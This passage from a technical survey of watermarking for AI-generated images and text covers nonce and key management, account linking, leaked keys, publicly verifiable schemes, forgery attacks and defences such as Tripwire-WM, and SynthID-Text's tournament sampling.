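Every proof that covers many outputs requires that no nonce repeat under the same key. A provider can easily follow this rule when it generates images, but to check an image later, it has to find the nonce it used. Reusing nonces makes this search faster, but the proof's guarantee then no longer holds.

### What a repeated nonce reveals

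If Gaussian Shading repeats a key and nonce for one user, the keystream repeats, so the two latents have the same 16,384 signs. Their magnitudes are still independent, but the latents have a correlation of 2/π, or about 0.64, compared with close to 0 for two ordinary latents.

Thietke and colleagues use this to win their own IND$-CPA game. The adversary requests an image for some message and nonce, submits the same pair as its challenge, inverts both images and compares the signs. If inversion gets 10 per cent of the signs wrong, two marked images agree in about 82 per cent of positions, while a marked and an ordinary image agree in about 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The adversary is therefore almost always right after one request. It can invert the images with a different diffusion model from the provider's.

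This attack works even if ChaCha20 has no weakness. The security proof passes each request to the cipher game. When a nonce repeats, the cipher returns the same bits, whereas a random source would return new ones, so the two are easy to tell apart. Thietke and colleagues point out that users of a well-designed service cannot choose the nonce, so the attack matters only if the provider repeats nonces.

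Reuse also harms privacy. If images from two users share a key and nonce, comparing the images' signs cancels the keystream and leaves the XOR of the two users' identifiers, repeated 64 times. Anyone who knows one identifier can then work out the other.

Thietke and colleagues measured the effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1. For FID, they generated 1,000 images from COCO captions and repeated the test five times. They also measured how well each image matched its caption (CLIP score) and how much images for the same prompt differed (LPIPS, where higher values mean more variety).

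| | No watermark | New nonce for each image | Repeated nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 66.75 | 66.65 | 68.97 |
| CLIP score | 0.331 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| LPIPS | 0.630 | 0.627 | 0.547 |

With a repeated nonce, variety fell by 13 per cent, and images for the same prompt had similar layouts. The CLIP score did not change because each image still fitted its caption. FID rose by only 3 per cent, probably because the captions already made the images differ. A provider that judges images one at a time could miss the problem.

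With a fixed key and message, each latent coordinate loses half of its range, so the user can reach only one of 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ equally likely regions of the full space. Gesny and Giboulot understate this loss when they write that it cuts the space of latents in half and that FID does not reflect it. FID rose in tests by Thietke and colleagues and by Gunn and colleagues. But Gesny and Giboulot are right that an average over users can hide individual harm, since an unlucky user might be stuck with latents that produce poor images.

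### Ways to manage keys and nonces

Thietke and colleagues compare several ways of choosing keys and nonces for Gaussian Shading and recommend a fixed key with a new nonce for every image. The scheme's published code also draws a new key each time, which requires more storage without improving security. The table adds another option, drawing nonces from a limited pool of P, which Lee and Chang say is a common shortcut.

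| Configuration | Undetectable over many images? | What the provider stores | Keystreams to try for each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same key, new nonce | Yes | One key and every nonce | One for every image ever made |
| New key, new nonce | Yes | Every key and every nonce | One for every image ever made |
| New key, same nonce | Yes | Every key and one nonce | One for every image ever made |
| Same key, same nonce | No | One key and one nonce | One |
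| Same key, pool of P nonces | No | One key and P nonces | P |
| Same key, nonce hidden in the image | Yes, if the pseudorandom code is also secure | A fixed set of keys | One, after decoding the nonce |

Drawing nonces from a pool only delays reuse. If a provider picks at random from 1,000 nonces, one user's first 38 images will probably include two with the same nonce. An adversary can find those two by comparing the signs of every pair of images. With a pool of P nonces, the time to the first repeat grows only in proportion to √P, while the detector's work grows in proportion to P.

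Google counts more than 180 billion pieces of content with its SynthID watermark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). If a provider had made that many images with Gaussian Shading, the nonces would take up about 2 terabytes, which is manageable. But to check a single image against all of them, the detector would have to compute about 370 terabytes of keystream. A processor core that produced 2 gigabytes per second would need about two days.

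False alarms also become more likely as the number of candidates grows. *Gaussian Shading++* gives the overall rate for N candidates as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or about Np, where p is the rate for one candidate. To keep the overall rate at one in a million, a detector with a single candidate needs 167 of the 256 identifier bits to match. With 180 billion candidates it needs 196, even if the provider has stored which user each nonce belongs to. An unaltered image easily passes the higher threshold because it contains 64 copies of each bit, so the computation is the more serious obstacle.

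Hiding the nonce in the image removes the need to search for it, but the nonce must still be long enough to make repeats unlikely. The image watermark of Gunn and colleagues uses 39-bit random strings, so two of the first 870,000 images probably share a string. If those two also carry the same message, nearly all of their signs agree.

### Repeated numbers in text

Designers of text samplers face the same choice. In *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) study what happens when a sampler uses the same pseudorandom numbers for two responses. They call a watermark strongly distortion-free if several responses together have the same distribution as independent unwatermarked responses. They prove that no watermark can have this property when the numbers repeat.

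Watermarked responses that use the same pseudorandom numbers are not independent, even if the sampler is distortion-free. Let F be the probability that the sampler outputs a certain token under a given key, and let p be the model's own probability for that token. In a distortion-free sampler, F averages to p over all keys. Two responses that use the same numbers both contain the token with probability E[F²], while independent responses both contain it with probability p². The difference is the variance of F, which is zero only if the key has no effect on the token, in which case there is no watermark.

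Wu and colleagues measure the bias by the average distance between the model's token distribution and the distribution under one key. For Aaronson's rule, this distance is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.42 for a choice between "yes" at 0.7 and "no" at 0.3. For the same choice, the distance is 0.30 under a gentler sampler that orders the tokens by the key, drops the first half of the probability and doubles the rest.

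Their own scheme, the beta-watermark, keeps part of the first half. They generated 100 summaries for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the average perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) with that of unmarked summaries. The average gap was 0.30 between two unmarked sets, 1.89 for Aaronson's rule, 0.38 for the gentler sampler and 0.31 for the weakest beta-watermark. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the weakest beta-watermark was detected in only 41 per cent of texts, compared with 95 per cent for the gentler sampler.

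Wu and colleagues also conclude that repetition is inevitable in existing schemes. They rule out a new secret key for each response because, at a fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate approaches 1 as the number of keys grows. But a provider can raise the threshold. For a roughly Gaussian score, a false-alarm rate of one in a million requires a threshold of 4.8 standard deviations with one key and 7.0 with a million keys. Longer texts can make up for the higher threshold, but the detector still has to try a million keys.

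In drawing their conclusion, they also overlook the nonce in the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir. They describe the scheme's numbers as depending only on the key and the token's position. If that were true, every response would reuse the same numbers.

### Several providers with one key

The proofs in Gaussian Shading and in the paper by Thietke and colleagues cover only a single provider. The following derivation is in neither paper, but it uses only their definition of security. Suppose M providers have different image models and share one cipher key. An adversary D may request images from all of them and must decide whether all or none add watermarks.

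The reduction for a single provider turns D into a program B that attacks the cipher, with one change. B sends every provider's messages to the same cipher game, each with a new nonce, and runs the model of whichever provider D has asked for an image. The two programs have the same advantage, which is at most

ε(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_M),

where qᵢ is the number of images from provider i and ε(q) is the largest advantage of any efficient, nonce-respecting adversary that makes q queries to the cipher. The models may be completely different because B runs each of them itself. All the providers' outputs simply count as one adversary's queries, so sharing a key preserves indistinguishability.

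But the providers now have to avoid repeating each other's nonces as well as their own. If each one numbers its images from zero, their tenth images all have the same nonce. They can prevent this by reserving part of the nonce to identify the provider. With 16 of the 96 bits for the provider and 80 for a counter, 65,536 providers could share a key without repeating a nonce.

They could also draw nonces at random without coordinating. For N outputs and b-bit nonces, the expected number of colliding pairs is about N²/2ᵇ⁺¹. When this number is small, it is also approximately the probability of at least one collision. The table lists the expected number for 180 billion outputs.

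| Length of the nonce | Expected number of colliding pairs |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | 3.8 trillion |
| 64 bits | 880 |
| 96 bits | 0.0000002, or about 2⁻²² |
| 128 bits | About 2⁻⁵⁴ |

With ChaCha20's 96-bit nonces, the chance of any collision is therefore about one in five million. A collision would expose only the two images involved, and only to an adversary who had both.

Providers can also share a key under the undetectable text scheme. Its proof bounds the chance that a new opening matches any given earlier one, no matter which model wrote that one, so the same bound holds for the combined responses of all providers.

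### When two language models share random numbers

The result is different for text schemes that compute their numbers only from the key and the last few tokens. If two providers share a key, both models get the same numbers whenever those tokens match. Any single response from either model still has the right distribution, but the two models' choices are correlated.

Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, calculate the size of this effect for the Gumbel-max form of Aaronson's rule. Their aim was to speed up a large language model by having a small one guess its next tokens. If the models give token i the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, they choose the same token with probability

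Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ),

where j runs over the tokens that both models can produce.

For example, suppose one model gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The term for "yes" is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the term for "no" is 1/(7/3 + 1) = 0.3. The models therefore agree 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they sampled independently. Over 100 different such contexts, we expect 80 agreements instead of 50, a difference of six standard deviations. An adversary who can query both services and knows their models' probabilities can detect the excess agreement without the key.

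Daliri and colleagues found that, on real next-token distributions, the rate of agreement is often close to the highest possible for the two distributions. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) used the effect deliberately, giving different models the same random numbers to make comparisons less noisy. It needed up to 75 per cent fewer samples to reach the same conclusions.

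These correlations can occur even if each provider keeps its own record of past contexts, because a context can be new to both. To prevent them, the providers would have to share a record or each include its own name in the PRF input. The correlations would also mostly disappear if the models had different vocabularies and the PRF took token IDs as input, since the same words would then give different inputs.

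### What sharing a key costs

Even when the proof holds, if several providers share a key, a positive result shows that someone with the key probably generated the content, but not which provider did. Embedding a provider's name in the message helps only if the providers trust each other, because any of them could embed another's name.

The proof protects user identifiers from outsiders, but every provider that shares the key can read the identifiers in its competitors' images. A key leak at one provider also exposes the watermarks of all the others that share it.

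Companies can share a detector without sharing a key. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that one public website can check content from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. Such a website could hold a separate key for each company and try them all.

### Separate keys

If M providers draw independent keys, a hybrid argument bounds the total loss of security. It starts with all M services watermarked and replaces the ciphertexts with random bits, one provider at a time, until every service is ordinary. If an adversary could detect one of these replacements, a program could use the adversary to attack that provider's key, drawing the other keys itself. Each replacement therefore changes the probability that the adversary gives a particular answer by at most ε, the largest advantage against a single key, and the total advantage is at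 most Mε.

The same bound applies if one provider gives each account its own key. With a billion accounts (about 2³⁰) and ε = 2⁻⁸⁰, the total is at most 2⁻⁵⁰. The factor M isn't always an artefact of the proof, since someone who guesses keys at random has M targets instead of one. For 256-bit keys, the extra targets make no practical difference.

The main drawback of having many keys is the extra work in detection. Cohen and colleagues reject giving each user a separate key because the detector would have to try them all. Their scheme instead draws two keys for each bit position in the user numbers, one for 0 and one for 1, and marks a user's text with the keys that match that user's bits. A billion users need 30 bits, so 60 keys are enough. The hybrid argument then loses a factor of at most 60. However, tracing a user requires much more text than detecting a simple mark.

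A provider can also use several keys without assigning them to accounts. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) describes a provider that picks a random key from a pool for each request. The detector tries every key and accepts the content only if exactly one gives a significant result. The paper presents this as simpler than replacing the key after a certain number of outputs, because it is unclear what that number should be.

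### Linking outputs to an account

Giving each account its own key can reveal who generated an output, even if the watermark contains no identifier. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, tested this with up to 16 simulated accounts, each with a permanent key. They distinguish internal observers, who can run the detector for every key and know which account each key belongs to, from external observers, who have only outputs from known accounts.

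Their internal observer tries every key and chooses the one with the highest score, if that score passes a threshold. They tested nine text watermarks and three image watermarks, including Gaussian Shading and the undetectable scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir. With 16 accounts, the observer identified the right account for at least 96 per cent of outputs with every method. Gesny and Giboulot had argued that a provider with many keys could hardly tell which one to trust, but this was not a problem with 16 keys. The threshold had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per key, so with a million accounts an output would pass the threshold for about 10,000 wrong keys, and one of them might have the highest score.

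The tests with an external observer covered only two schemes, the text watermark KGW and the image watermark Tree-Ring, neither of which preserves the model's distribution. KGW favours half of the vocabulary, and which half depends on the key and the previous token. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier on up to 4,000 outputs per account to identify the source of new outputs. With 16 accounts, random guessing would succeed 6.25 per cent of the time.

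- **KGW:** the classifier identified the right account for 73 per cent of texts. With only 100 training texts per account, it succeeded for 11 per cent.
- **Tree-Ring:** it identified the right account for 91 per cent of images. The accounts differed in the radius, shape and channel of the watermark as well as in the random key, which may have made the task easier.
- **Controls:** without a watermark, or with the same key for all accounts, accuracy was close to chance.

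The controls show that the classifier recognised the keys, not differences in subject or style. It is less clear how well this would work on real accounts. A second classifier, meant to detect one account's texts, flagged all 100 of them, but it also flagged 48 of 1,500 texts from others. If one text in every 1,000 came from that account, about 97 per cent of the flagged texts would belong to someone else.

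Aremu and colleagues expect undetectable watermarks to make external identification harder, but they did not test this. The hybrid argument gives a stronger answer for any scheme that is IND$-CPA-secure over many outputs. Suppose that n accounts use independent keys and send similar prompts, and an observer has to name the source of an anonymous output. Replacing every account's watermark with ordinary randomness changes the observer's success rate by at most nε. After that, the outputs of all accounts have the same distribution, so the observer can only guess. Its success rate with the watermark is therefore at most

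1/n + nε.

For 16 accounts and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, the bound is 6.25 per cent plus less than a ten-billionth. It holds for every efficient classifier, including one that analyses many anonymous outputs together.

The guarantee depends on fresh nonces. If Gaussian Shading gives each account its own key but never changes the nonce, all of an account's images have the same signs. An observer then needs one image from a known account, rather than thousands, to recognise the others. Sharing a key between accounts doesn't solve this if each account has its own identifier, because the fixed keystream turns each identifier into a fixed pattern of signs. Text schemes that are only distortion-free have a similar weakness, since an account with its own key tends to continue a given phrase the same way.

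Proofs of indistinguishability do not protect an account from an internal observer, because that observer has the keys. Aremu and colleagues suggest that providers assign keys to groups instead of individual accounts, replace them regularly and restrict access to the detector. Replacing keys prevents long-term tracking only if the observer cannot link an account's old and new keys.

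## Leaked keys, shared detectors and forgery

The challenger in the IND$-CPA game never reveals its key, so the proofs guarantee nothing once an outsider has it. Anyone with the key can win the game by running the detector and answering with its output. Their advantage is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is close to 1 for unedited images.

In a symmetric scheme, such as Gaussian Shading or the text sampler of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, the provider uses the same key to embed the watermark and to detect it. Someone who steals the key can therefore test everything the provider's customers have published, including texts from years ago. With Gaussian Shading, the thief can also read the identifier in each image and sort the images by account. If the thief knows who made one image, they can then link that person to all the others from the same account.

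The thief can also mark new content, using any user's identifier. A positive test then no longer shows that the provider's model made the content, unless there is proof that the content existed before the leak, and the provider may not know when the leak happened.

The thief also needs the nonces to test images from Gaussian Shading. If the provider uses a counter, the thief can try the values in order. If the nonces were random 96-bit values stored in a separate database, the thief would face 2⁹⁶ candidates for each image. The security proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the key is secret. *Gaussian Shading++* hides the nonce in the image, so anyone who steals all its keys can read the nonces too.

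If the key leaks, the quality guarantee still holds for past outputs. The proof bounds how much marked and unmarked images can differ on any quality score computable without the key, and the leak does not change the images. Someone with the key can compute new scores that distinguish marked images, such as agreement with the keystream, but these measure the watermark rather than image quality. The guarantee does not cover outputs made after the leak, because a user who knows the key can choose prompts that depend on it.

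### Rotating keys

A watermark provider can limit the damage from a leaked key by replacing its key regularly. If it deleted old keys, as messaging services do, it could no longer recognise its old content, but it can store them more securely, since the servers that generate content need only the current one. If the provider changes keys every month and one leaks, the thief can identify and forge only that month's outputs. Outputs from other months remain undetectable to the thief if the provider drew the keys independently.

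This makes detection harder, because the date a text was generated can rarely be determined from the text, so the detector must try every key. As with stored nonces, more candidates require a higher threshold. Ten years of monthly keys make 120 candidates. To keep the false-alarm rate at one in a million, the threshold must then rise from about 4.8 to 5.6 standard deviations, and the detector needs roughly 40 per cent more text to find the mark equally often.

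Key rotation does not help if the thief breaks into the detector, which needs access to all the keys. Even if only one month's key leaks, the provider has to stop relying on that key and can no longer attribute its own genuine outputs from that month.

Keeping repeated responses varied is another reason to rotate keys when a sampler is only distortion-free, and *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) points out that the provider must manage this rotation carefully.

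### Separating marking from testing

A provider can limit what someone can do with a leaked key by using different keys for marking and testing. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, give two reasons to let everyone test. A patient may not want to send a company a medical summary to find out whether the company's model wrote it. And a court should not have to rely on a company's detector when that company is accused of generating a text. Publishing a symmetric key would let everyone test, but it would also let everyone forge the mark.

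The table compares designs that divide these powers, or that limit what a tester can do with them.

| Design | Who can mark | Who can test | What the theorems establish | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key codes of Christ and Gunn | Anyone | Holder of the decoding key | Undetectable even to people with the encoding key | LPN, in one version with planted XOR |
| Signed text of Fairoze and colleagues | Holder of the signing key | Anyone | Unforgeable, and undetectable without the public key | Secure signatures, hashes that behave like random functions, entropy in every block |
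| Robust signatures of Lin and colleagues | Holder of the signing key | A key holder or anyone, depending on the version | Undetectable without the keys, unforgeable and robust to substitutions | Secure signatures and hashes, plus subexponential LPN (secret testing) or random-function hashes (public testing) |
| Attribute-based keys | Holder of the master key | Holders of limited keys, for permitted topics | Undetectable outside the permitted topics | Constrained PRFs, pseudorandom codes, a reliable classifier |
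| Permuted codes of Christ, Golowich and colleagues | Holder of the secret key | Holder of the secret key | Robust to a constant fraction of edits, even if the remover has the key | None for robustness, the permuted codes conjecture for undetectability |

Wang, Wang and colleagues focus on public-key codes because several companies could install the same encoding key while a regulator held the only decoding key. With a secret-key code, every company that can mark content can also detect marks, which makes it easier for a dishonest company to remove or forge them.

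The encoding key is safe to publish in theory, but attacks on parity-check codes showed that it is not safe at practical sizes. A positive test shows only that someone embedded the mark, and anyone could embed it in a genuine photograph to make the photograph look synthetic. The mark is therefore better suited to keeping generated text out of training data than to assigning blame.

### Signatures inside the text

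Fairoze and colleagues give the power to mark to one party by using a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. Their sampler works in three steps:

1. It draws a block of ℓ tokens from the model as usual.
2. It signs a hash of this block, adds error correction and XORs the result with another hash of the block, so that it looks random.
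3. For each bit of the result, it draws the next ℓ tokens repeatedly until their hash equals that bit.

The detector recomputes the hashes, decodes the signature and checks it against the first block. Suppose a forger who has the public key and many genuine outputs produces a text that the detector accepts and that shares no passage of ℓ tokens with any of those outputs. The text must contain a valid signature on a new message, so the forger has broken the signature scheme.

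The last step takes two attempts per bit on average. A provider can shorten the marked passage by storing β bits in each block, but each block then takes about 2^β attempts.

The method requires unpredictable blocks. If no version of a block has probability above 2^(−α), Fairoze and colleagues show that the hash splits the possible blocks into two nearly equal halves. Except with probability 2·2^(−α), each half's probability is within

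½ · √α · 2^(−α/2)

of one half. This is also the largest change that the sampler can make to a block's distribution. For α = 16 it is about 0.8 percentage points. Over a signature of 400 encoded bits, the bounds add up to more than 1, so they no longer guarantee anything. For α = 64 the total is below one in a million. But if text has about one bit of entropy per word, each block then needs some 64 words and the marked passage about 26,000. The robustness theorem requires twice that much unedited text.

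Christ and Gunn combine signatures with a robust detector. Each block after the first carries a codeword that encodes a signature on the response so far. A public attribution test checks the signature and returns the part of the text that the model wrote word for word. A separate detector looks only for codewords, so it tolerates edits.

The public key for attribution includes the code's decoding key, which in a secret-key code is also the encoding key. If the provider publishes it, anyone can create text that the robust detector accepts, and only the signatures would still show where a text came from.

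Lin and colleagues designed signatures that survive edits. Their method uses a hash function whose outputs can be compared to tell whether two messages differ in at most a set fraction of their bits. The signer hashes the message and signs the hash with an ordinary signature scheme. To check an edited message, the verifier checks the signature on the original hash, then compares that hash with the hash of the edited message. To pass off a very different message as signed, a forger would have to break the ordinary signature scheme or find two very different messages whose hashes appear close.

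In the watermark, each block of text carries the robust signature of the block before it. With suitable hashes, the verifier can also reconstruct the original wording. An instructor could then see what the model wrote before a student changed it, and decide whether the student's use of AI was permitted.

No later block carries a signature for the final one, so the unforgeability theorem covers all blocks except the last. The theorems also cover only substitutions, because one inserted word shifts every later block boundary. The version with secret testing tolerates a constant fraction of changed bits. The version with public testing embeds the signatures using the scheme of Fairoze and colleagues, and the fraction it tolerates shrinks as the blocks grow.

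### Receipts for images

*PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) lets anyone verify an image by checking both a watermark and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The producer computes a public number from its secret key, the prompt, the random seed and other settings, and this number determines the watermark pattern in the latent. The proof shows that its maker knew the key and recorded a correctly formed pattern. It also contains a hash of the image's exact pixels, so nobody can attach it to another image.

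If the hash function SHA-256 and the proof system are secure, a forger without the key cannot make a valid receipt for the producer's public number. The proof checks 32 of the 1,000 recorded positions. A record with half its entries wrong would pass less than once in four billion attempts, but one with a tenth wrong would pass about 3 per cent of the time.

Testing the pattern alone takes 0.72 seconds and works after ordinary compression. Ko and Kim project that producing a receipt would take 17 seconds, and changing any pixel requires a new receipt. The receipt does not establish that the image came from the recorded latent, because the proof uses only a hash of the image. Linking the image to the latent depends on the statistical test.

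PP-Mark does not preserve the model's distribution, and Ko and Kim say they aim for unforgeability instead of undetectability. Their sampler shifts a Gaussian coordinate by +α or −α, then rescales the result. Rescaling restores the variance, but the average fourth power still falls from 3 to 3 − 2α⁴/(1 + α²)², which someone with enough exact latents could measure.

### Limiting what a tester can learn

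Even an authorised tester can misuse a detector. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* describes three dangers. Someone could edit a text until the detector no longer finds the mark. A company with permission to check published reports could also check its employees' private drafts. And anyone who scanned a person's public posts could learn which subjects that person asks an AI about and use that knowledge for targeted phishing.

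The paper's remedy is a detection key that works only for certain kinds of output. At a conference, for example, each area chair could receive a key for one subject. A classifier labels each output with its subject, and the sampler applies a PRF to that label to get the key for a pseudorandom code. The PRF is constrained, which means that the holder of the master key can issue limited keys that compute the function only for permitted labels. To the holder of a limited key, the function's values for all other labels still look random.

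If a chair's key leaks, the damage is therefore limited to one subject. The chair can still misuse the key within that subject, for example by helping an author remove a mark. Because the design uses secret-key codes, a chair who can detect marks in a subject can also create them there.

The proof requires the classifier to almost always give two answers to the same prompt the same label. A small edit must also change the label with only negligible probability, even if an attacker chooses the edit. Real classifiers fall far short of this. If an edit changes the label, the detector computes the wrong key and misses the watermark.

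### When the remover has the detection key

For most codes, a leaked detection key makes removal much easier. Suppose the detector for the image watermark of Gunn and colleagues, with three-bit checks, counts failed checks and has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Random errors would have to flip about 37 per cent of the signs to hide the mark. Someone who knew the checks could hide it by flipping roughly 17 per cent, choosing signs that each break about three checks.

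The permuted codes of Christ, Golowich and colleagues avoid this weakness because the underlying error-correcting code corrects any pattern of errors up to a fixed limit, even if the remover has the key and unlimited computing time. If the permuted codes conjecture is false, the watermark might be detectable, but it would be just as robust.

Christ, Golowich and colleagues point out that a provider could therefore let anyone verify the mark without making it easier to remove. But publishing the key would make every output recognisable and let anyone forge the mark. They refer to the signature schemes for protection against forgery.

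### Why an undetectable mark can be forged

Undetectability does not rule out forgery. With a public-key code, for example, someone who has only the encoding key cannot detect the mark but can add it to any content.

Forgery is sometimes possible even when every key is secret. A stream cipher hides messages, but someone who knows the encrypted message can replace it with another of the same length without the key. Encryption software prevents this by adding an authentication tag. Gaussian Shading has no such tag, so a person who knew two users' identifiers could turn a latent carrying one identifier into a valid latent carrying the other.

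The main threat to image watermarks is copying. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024) demonstrated forgeries against Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading without the key. According to Wang, Sun and colleagues, the same approach succeeds against the watermark of Gunn and colleagues and against *Gaussian Shading++*. The attacker needs one marked image and a diffusion model, which need not be the provider's. There are two kinds of forgery:

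- In reprompting, the attacker generates a new picture of any subject, and it carries the mark.
- In imprinting, the attacker transfers the mark to an existing picture, such as a news photograph, that still looks almost the same.

Both attacks work because inversion requires no secret. The copied latent contains a valid codeword, however random it looks. Yang and colleagues assumed that the provider would prevent forgery by keeping its model private, but a substitute model is often similar enough for the attack to work. *CSGuard* (2026) attributes the weakness to the near-symmetry between generating an image and inverting it, and proposes an additional constraint on generation that breaks this symmetry.

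Someone can make a false attribution without altering the content. *Let Watermarks Speak* (Bai, 2025) gives the example of someone who presents a chatbot's genuine advice on cooking a steak as its reply to a question about a dead pet. Bai's sampler embeds a hash of the prompt in the answer, so the key holder can check whether a prompt and answer belong together.

### Choosing a random key for each request

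Some forgers collect many marked outputs and train a model to imitate the watermark. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues defend against this by choosing the key for each output at random from r keys. A forger who cannot sort the outputs by key learns a mixture of all the watermarks, so the detector reports a forgery if two or more keys give a positive result.

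Suppose that a forgery triggers each key independently with probability p. The chance that exactly one key responds is

r · p · (1 − p)^(r−1),

which is largest at p = 1/r, where it equals (1 − 1/r)^(r−1). This limit does not depend on how many outputs the forger has collected. It is 42 per cent for four keys and never falls below 37 per cent, however many keys the provider adds.

The measured success rates were much lower. Aremu, Hussein and colleagues tested four text watermarks that bias word choice. Forgers produced harmful text with the mark in up to 87 per cent of attempts against a single key, and in as few as 1 per cent against four keys. In a small test with Tree-Ring images, the rate fell from 100 to 2 per cent.

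A likely reason is that, by the formula, a forgery that triggers each of four keys 87 per cent of the time triggers exactly one of them in only 0.8 per cent of cases. A forger who imitated the watermark less strongly might do better, since the 42 per cent limit is reached at p = ¼. Aremu, Hussein and colleagues state that their bound is conditional and does not amount to cryptographic unforgeability.

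The rule also misclassifies some genuine content as forged. With four keys and an overall false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about 0.75 per cent of genuine outputs would match a second key by chance.

Random keys do not protect against a forger who copies the latent of a single image. That image is watermarked with one key, so a forgery made from it triggers exactly one key and the detector accepts it.

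### Tying the mark to the picture

A watermark can resist copying if it depends on what the image shows. *SemBind* (2026) links the signs of the latent to the image's content, so a copied latent should fail the test on a different image. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that SemBind still accepted up to 55.0 per cent of imprinted forgeries and 46.2 per cent of reprompted ones. The forgeries it rejected looked like unmarked images, so the provider would not have noticed the attack.

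Their own scheme, Tripwire-WM, uses the magnitudes of the latent, which carry no information in the watermarks that it builds on. To make an image, the provider proceeds as follows:

1. It gives the image a number and encodes that number in the signs.
2. It computes a reference magnitude for each coordinate from the number and a secret key, along with a string of random-looking bits.
3. It generates a draft image from this latent, and a secret neural network reduces the draft's content to a short code.
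4. It adds error correction to the code and XORs the result with the random-looking bits.
5. Where a resulting bit is 1, it moves the magnitude to the opposite percentile, and where the bit is 0, it leaves the magnitude alone.
6. It generates the final image from the altered latent.

For example, a magnitude of 0.39 lies at the 30th percentile for a Gaussian coordinate, so it is reflected to the 70th percentile, which is 1.04. The percentile of a random magnitude is uniform between 0 and 100 and stays uniform when reflected, so the latent keeps the same distribution. The XOR is essential because the draft depends on the reference magnitudes, and without the XOR the choice of magnitudes to move could depend on their own values. Wang, Sun and colleagues prove that, with the XOR, the combined watermark is undetectable if the original was.

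The detector inverts an image, reads its number and works out which magnitudes the provider moved. This gives it a description of the original image, which it compares with the image it was given. It accepts the image if the two match and otherwise reports a forgery, in which case the number identifies the image that the forger copied. Magnitudes near the middle of the range hardly move, so inversion errors can hide some bits. If too many bits are unreadable, the detector returns "unverified" and doesn't report a forgery.

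In tests with COCO captions, the forger used the provider's own model, which should give the best possible inversion. Tripwire-WM accepted none of the imprinted forgeries and reported all of them. It accepted at most 1.8 per cent of reprompted forgeries and at least 99 per cent of genuine images, at a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

Separate forgery detectors, which look for anomalies in a recovered latent, did much worse. One flagged 20 to 24 per cent of reprompted forgeries but also 97 to 98 per cent of blurred genuine images. Another rarely raised false alarms but flagged at most 21 per cent of those forgeries.

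Tripwire-WM has to generate every image twice, and its theorem covers undetectability but not resistance to forgery. That resistance depends on keeping a neural network's weights secret, and Wang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this secret, unlike a cryptographic key, has no computational guarantee. They also assume that the forger cannot query the detector, so their results do not show that a provider could safely offer the detector to the public.

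## Watermarks in use in 2026 and the guarantees behind them

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models, brought distribution-preserving watermarks into large-scale use. Its theorem guarantees that the watermark preserves the model's output distribution for one response at a time. Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026, and OpenAI introduced a text watermark of its own design in October.

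All three companies build on the same idea. Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, traces SynthID-Text to the sampling rule he devised at OpenAI in 2022. A colleague implemented and tested the rule, but OpenAI's leaders decided not to use it, mostly because they feared customers would switch to a model without a watermark.

### The tournament

At each step, the SynthID-Text sampler assigns a mark bit, either 0 or 1, to every token in the vocabulary by applying a pseudorandom function to the key, the last few tokens and that candidate next token. It repeats this with new bits for each of about 30 layers. The public version described in Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) uses a default window of five tokens, four of context plus the candidate.

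One can picture the selection as a knockout tournament. The model draws 2³⁰ candidates from its usual distribution and pairs them up. In each match, a candidate with bit 1 beats a candidate with bit 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners advance to the next round, which uses the next layer's bits, and the rounds continue until one token is left.

Nobody has to draw a billion candidates, because the effect of each round has a simple formula. Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*, who added SynthID-Text to two models that write DNA sequences, give it as

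p′(x) = p(x) · (1 + g(x) − G),

where g(x) is the mark bit of token x and G is the total probability of all tokens with bit 1. To see why, suppose that x has bit 1. Each of the two places in a match goes to x with probability p(x). From there x always beats an opponent with bit 0 and wins half the time against one with bit 1, so it wins with probability 2p(x) · ((1 − G) + G/2) = p(x) · (2 − G). The same reasoning gives p(x) · (1 − G) for a token with bit 0.

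For a choice between "yes" at 0.7 and "no" at 0.3, one layer has these effects:

| Bit of "yes" | Bit of "no" | New probability of "yes" | New probability of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The detector recomputes the mark bits of the tokens in a text and looks for too many 1s. In unmarked text, half of the bits are 1 on average. In the example, the winner of the first layer has bit 1 about 60.5 per cent of the time. Later layers contribute less because the earlier ones have removed much of the uncertainty, and a token with probability 1 contributes nothing in any layer.

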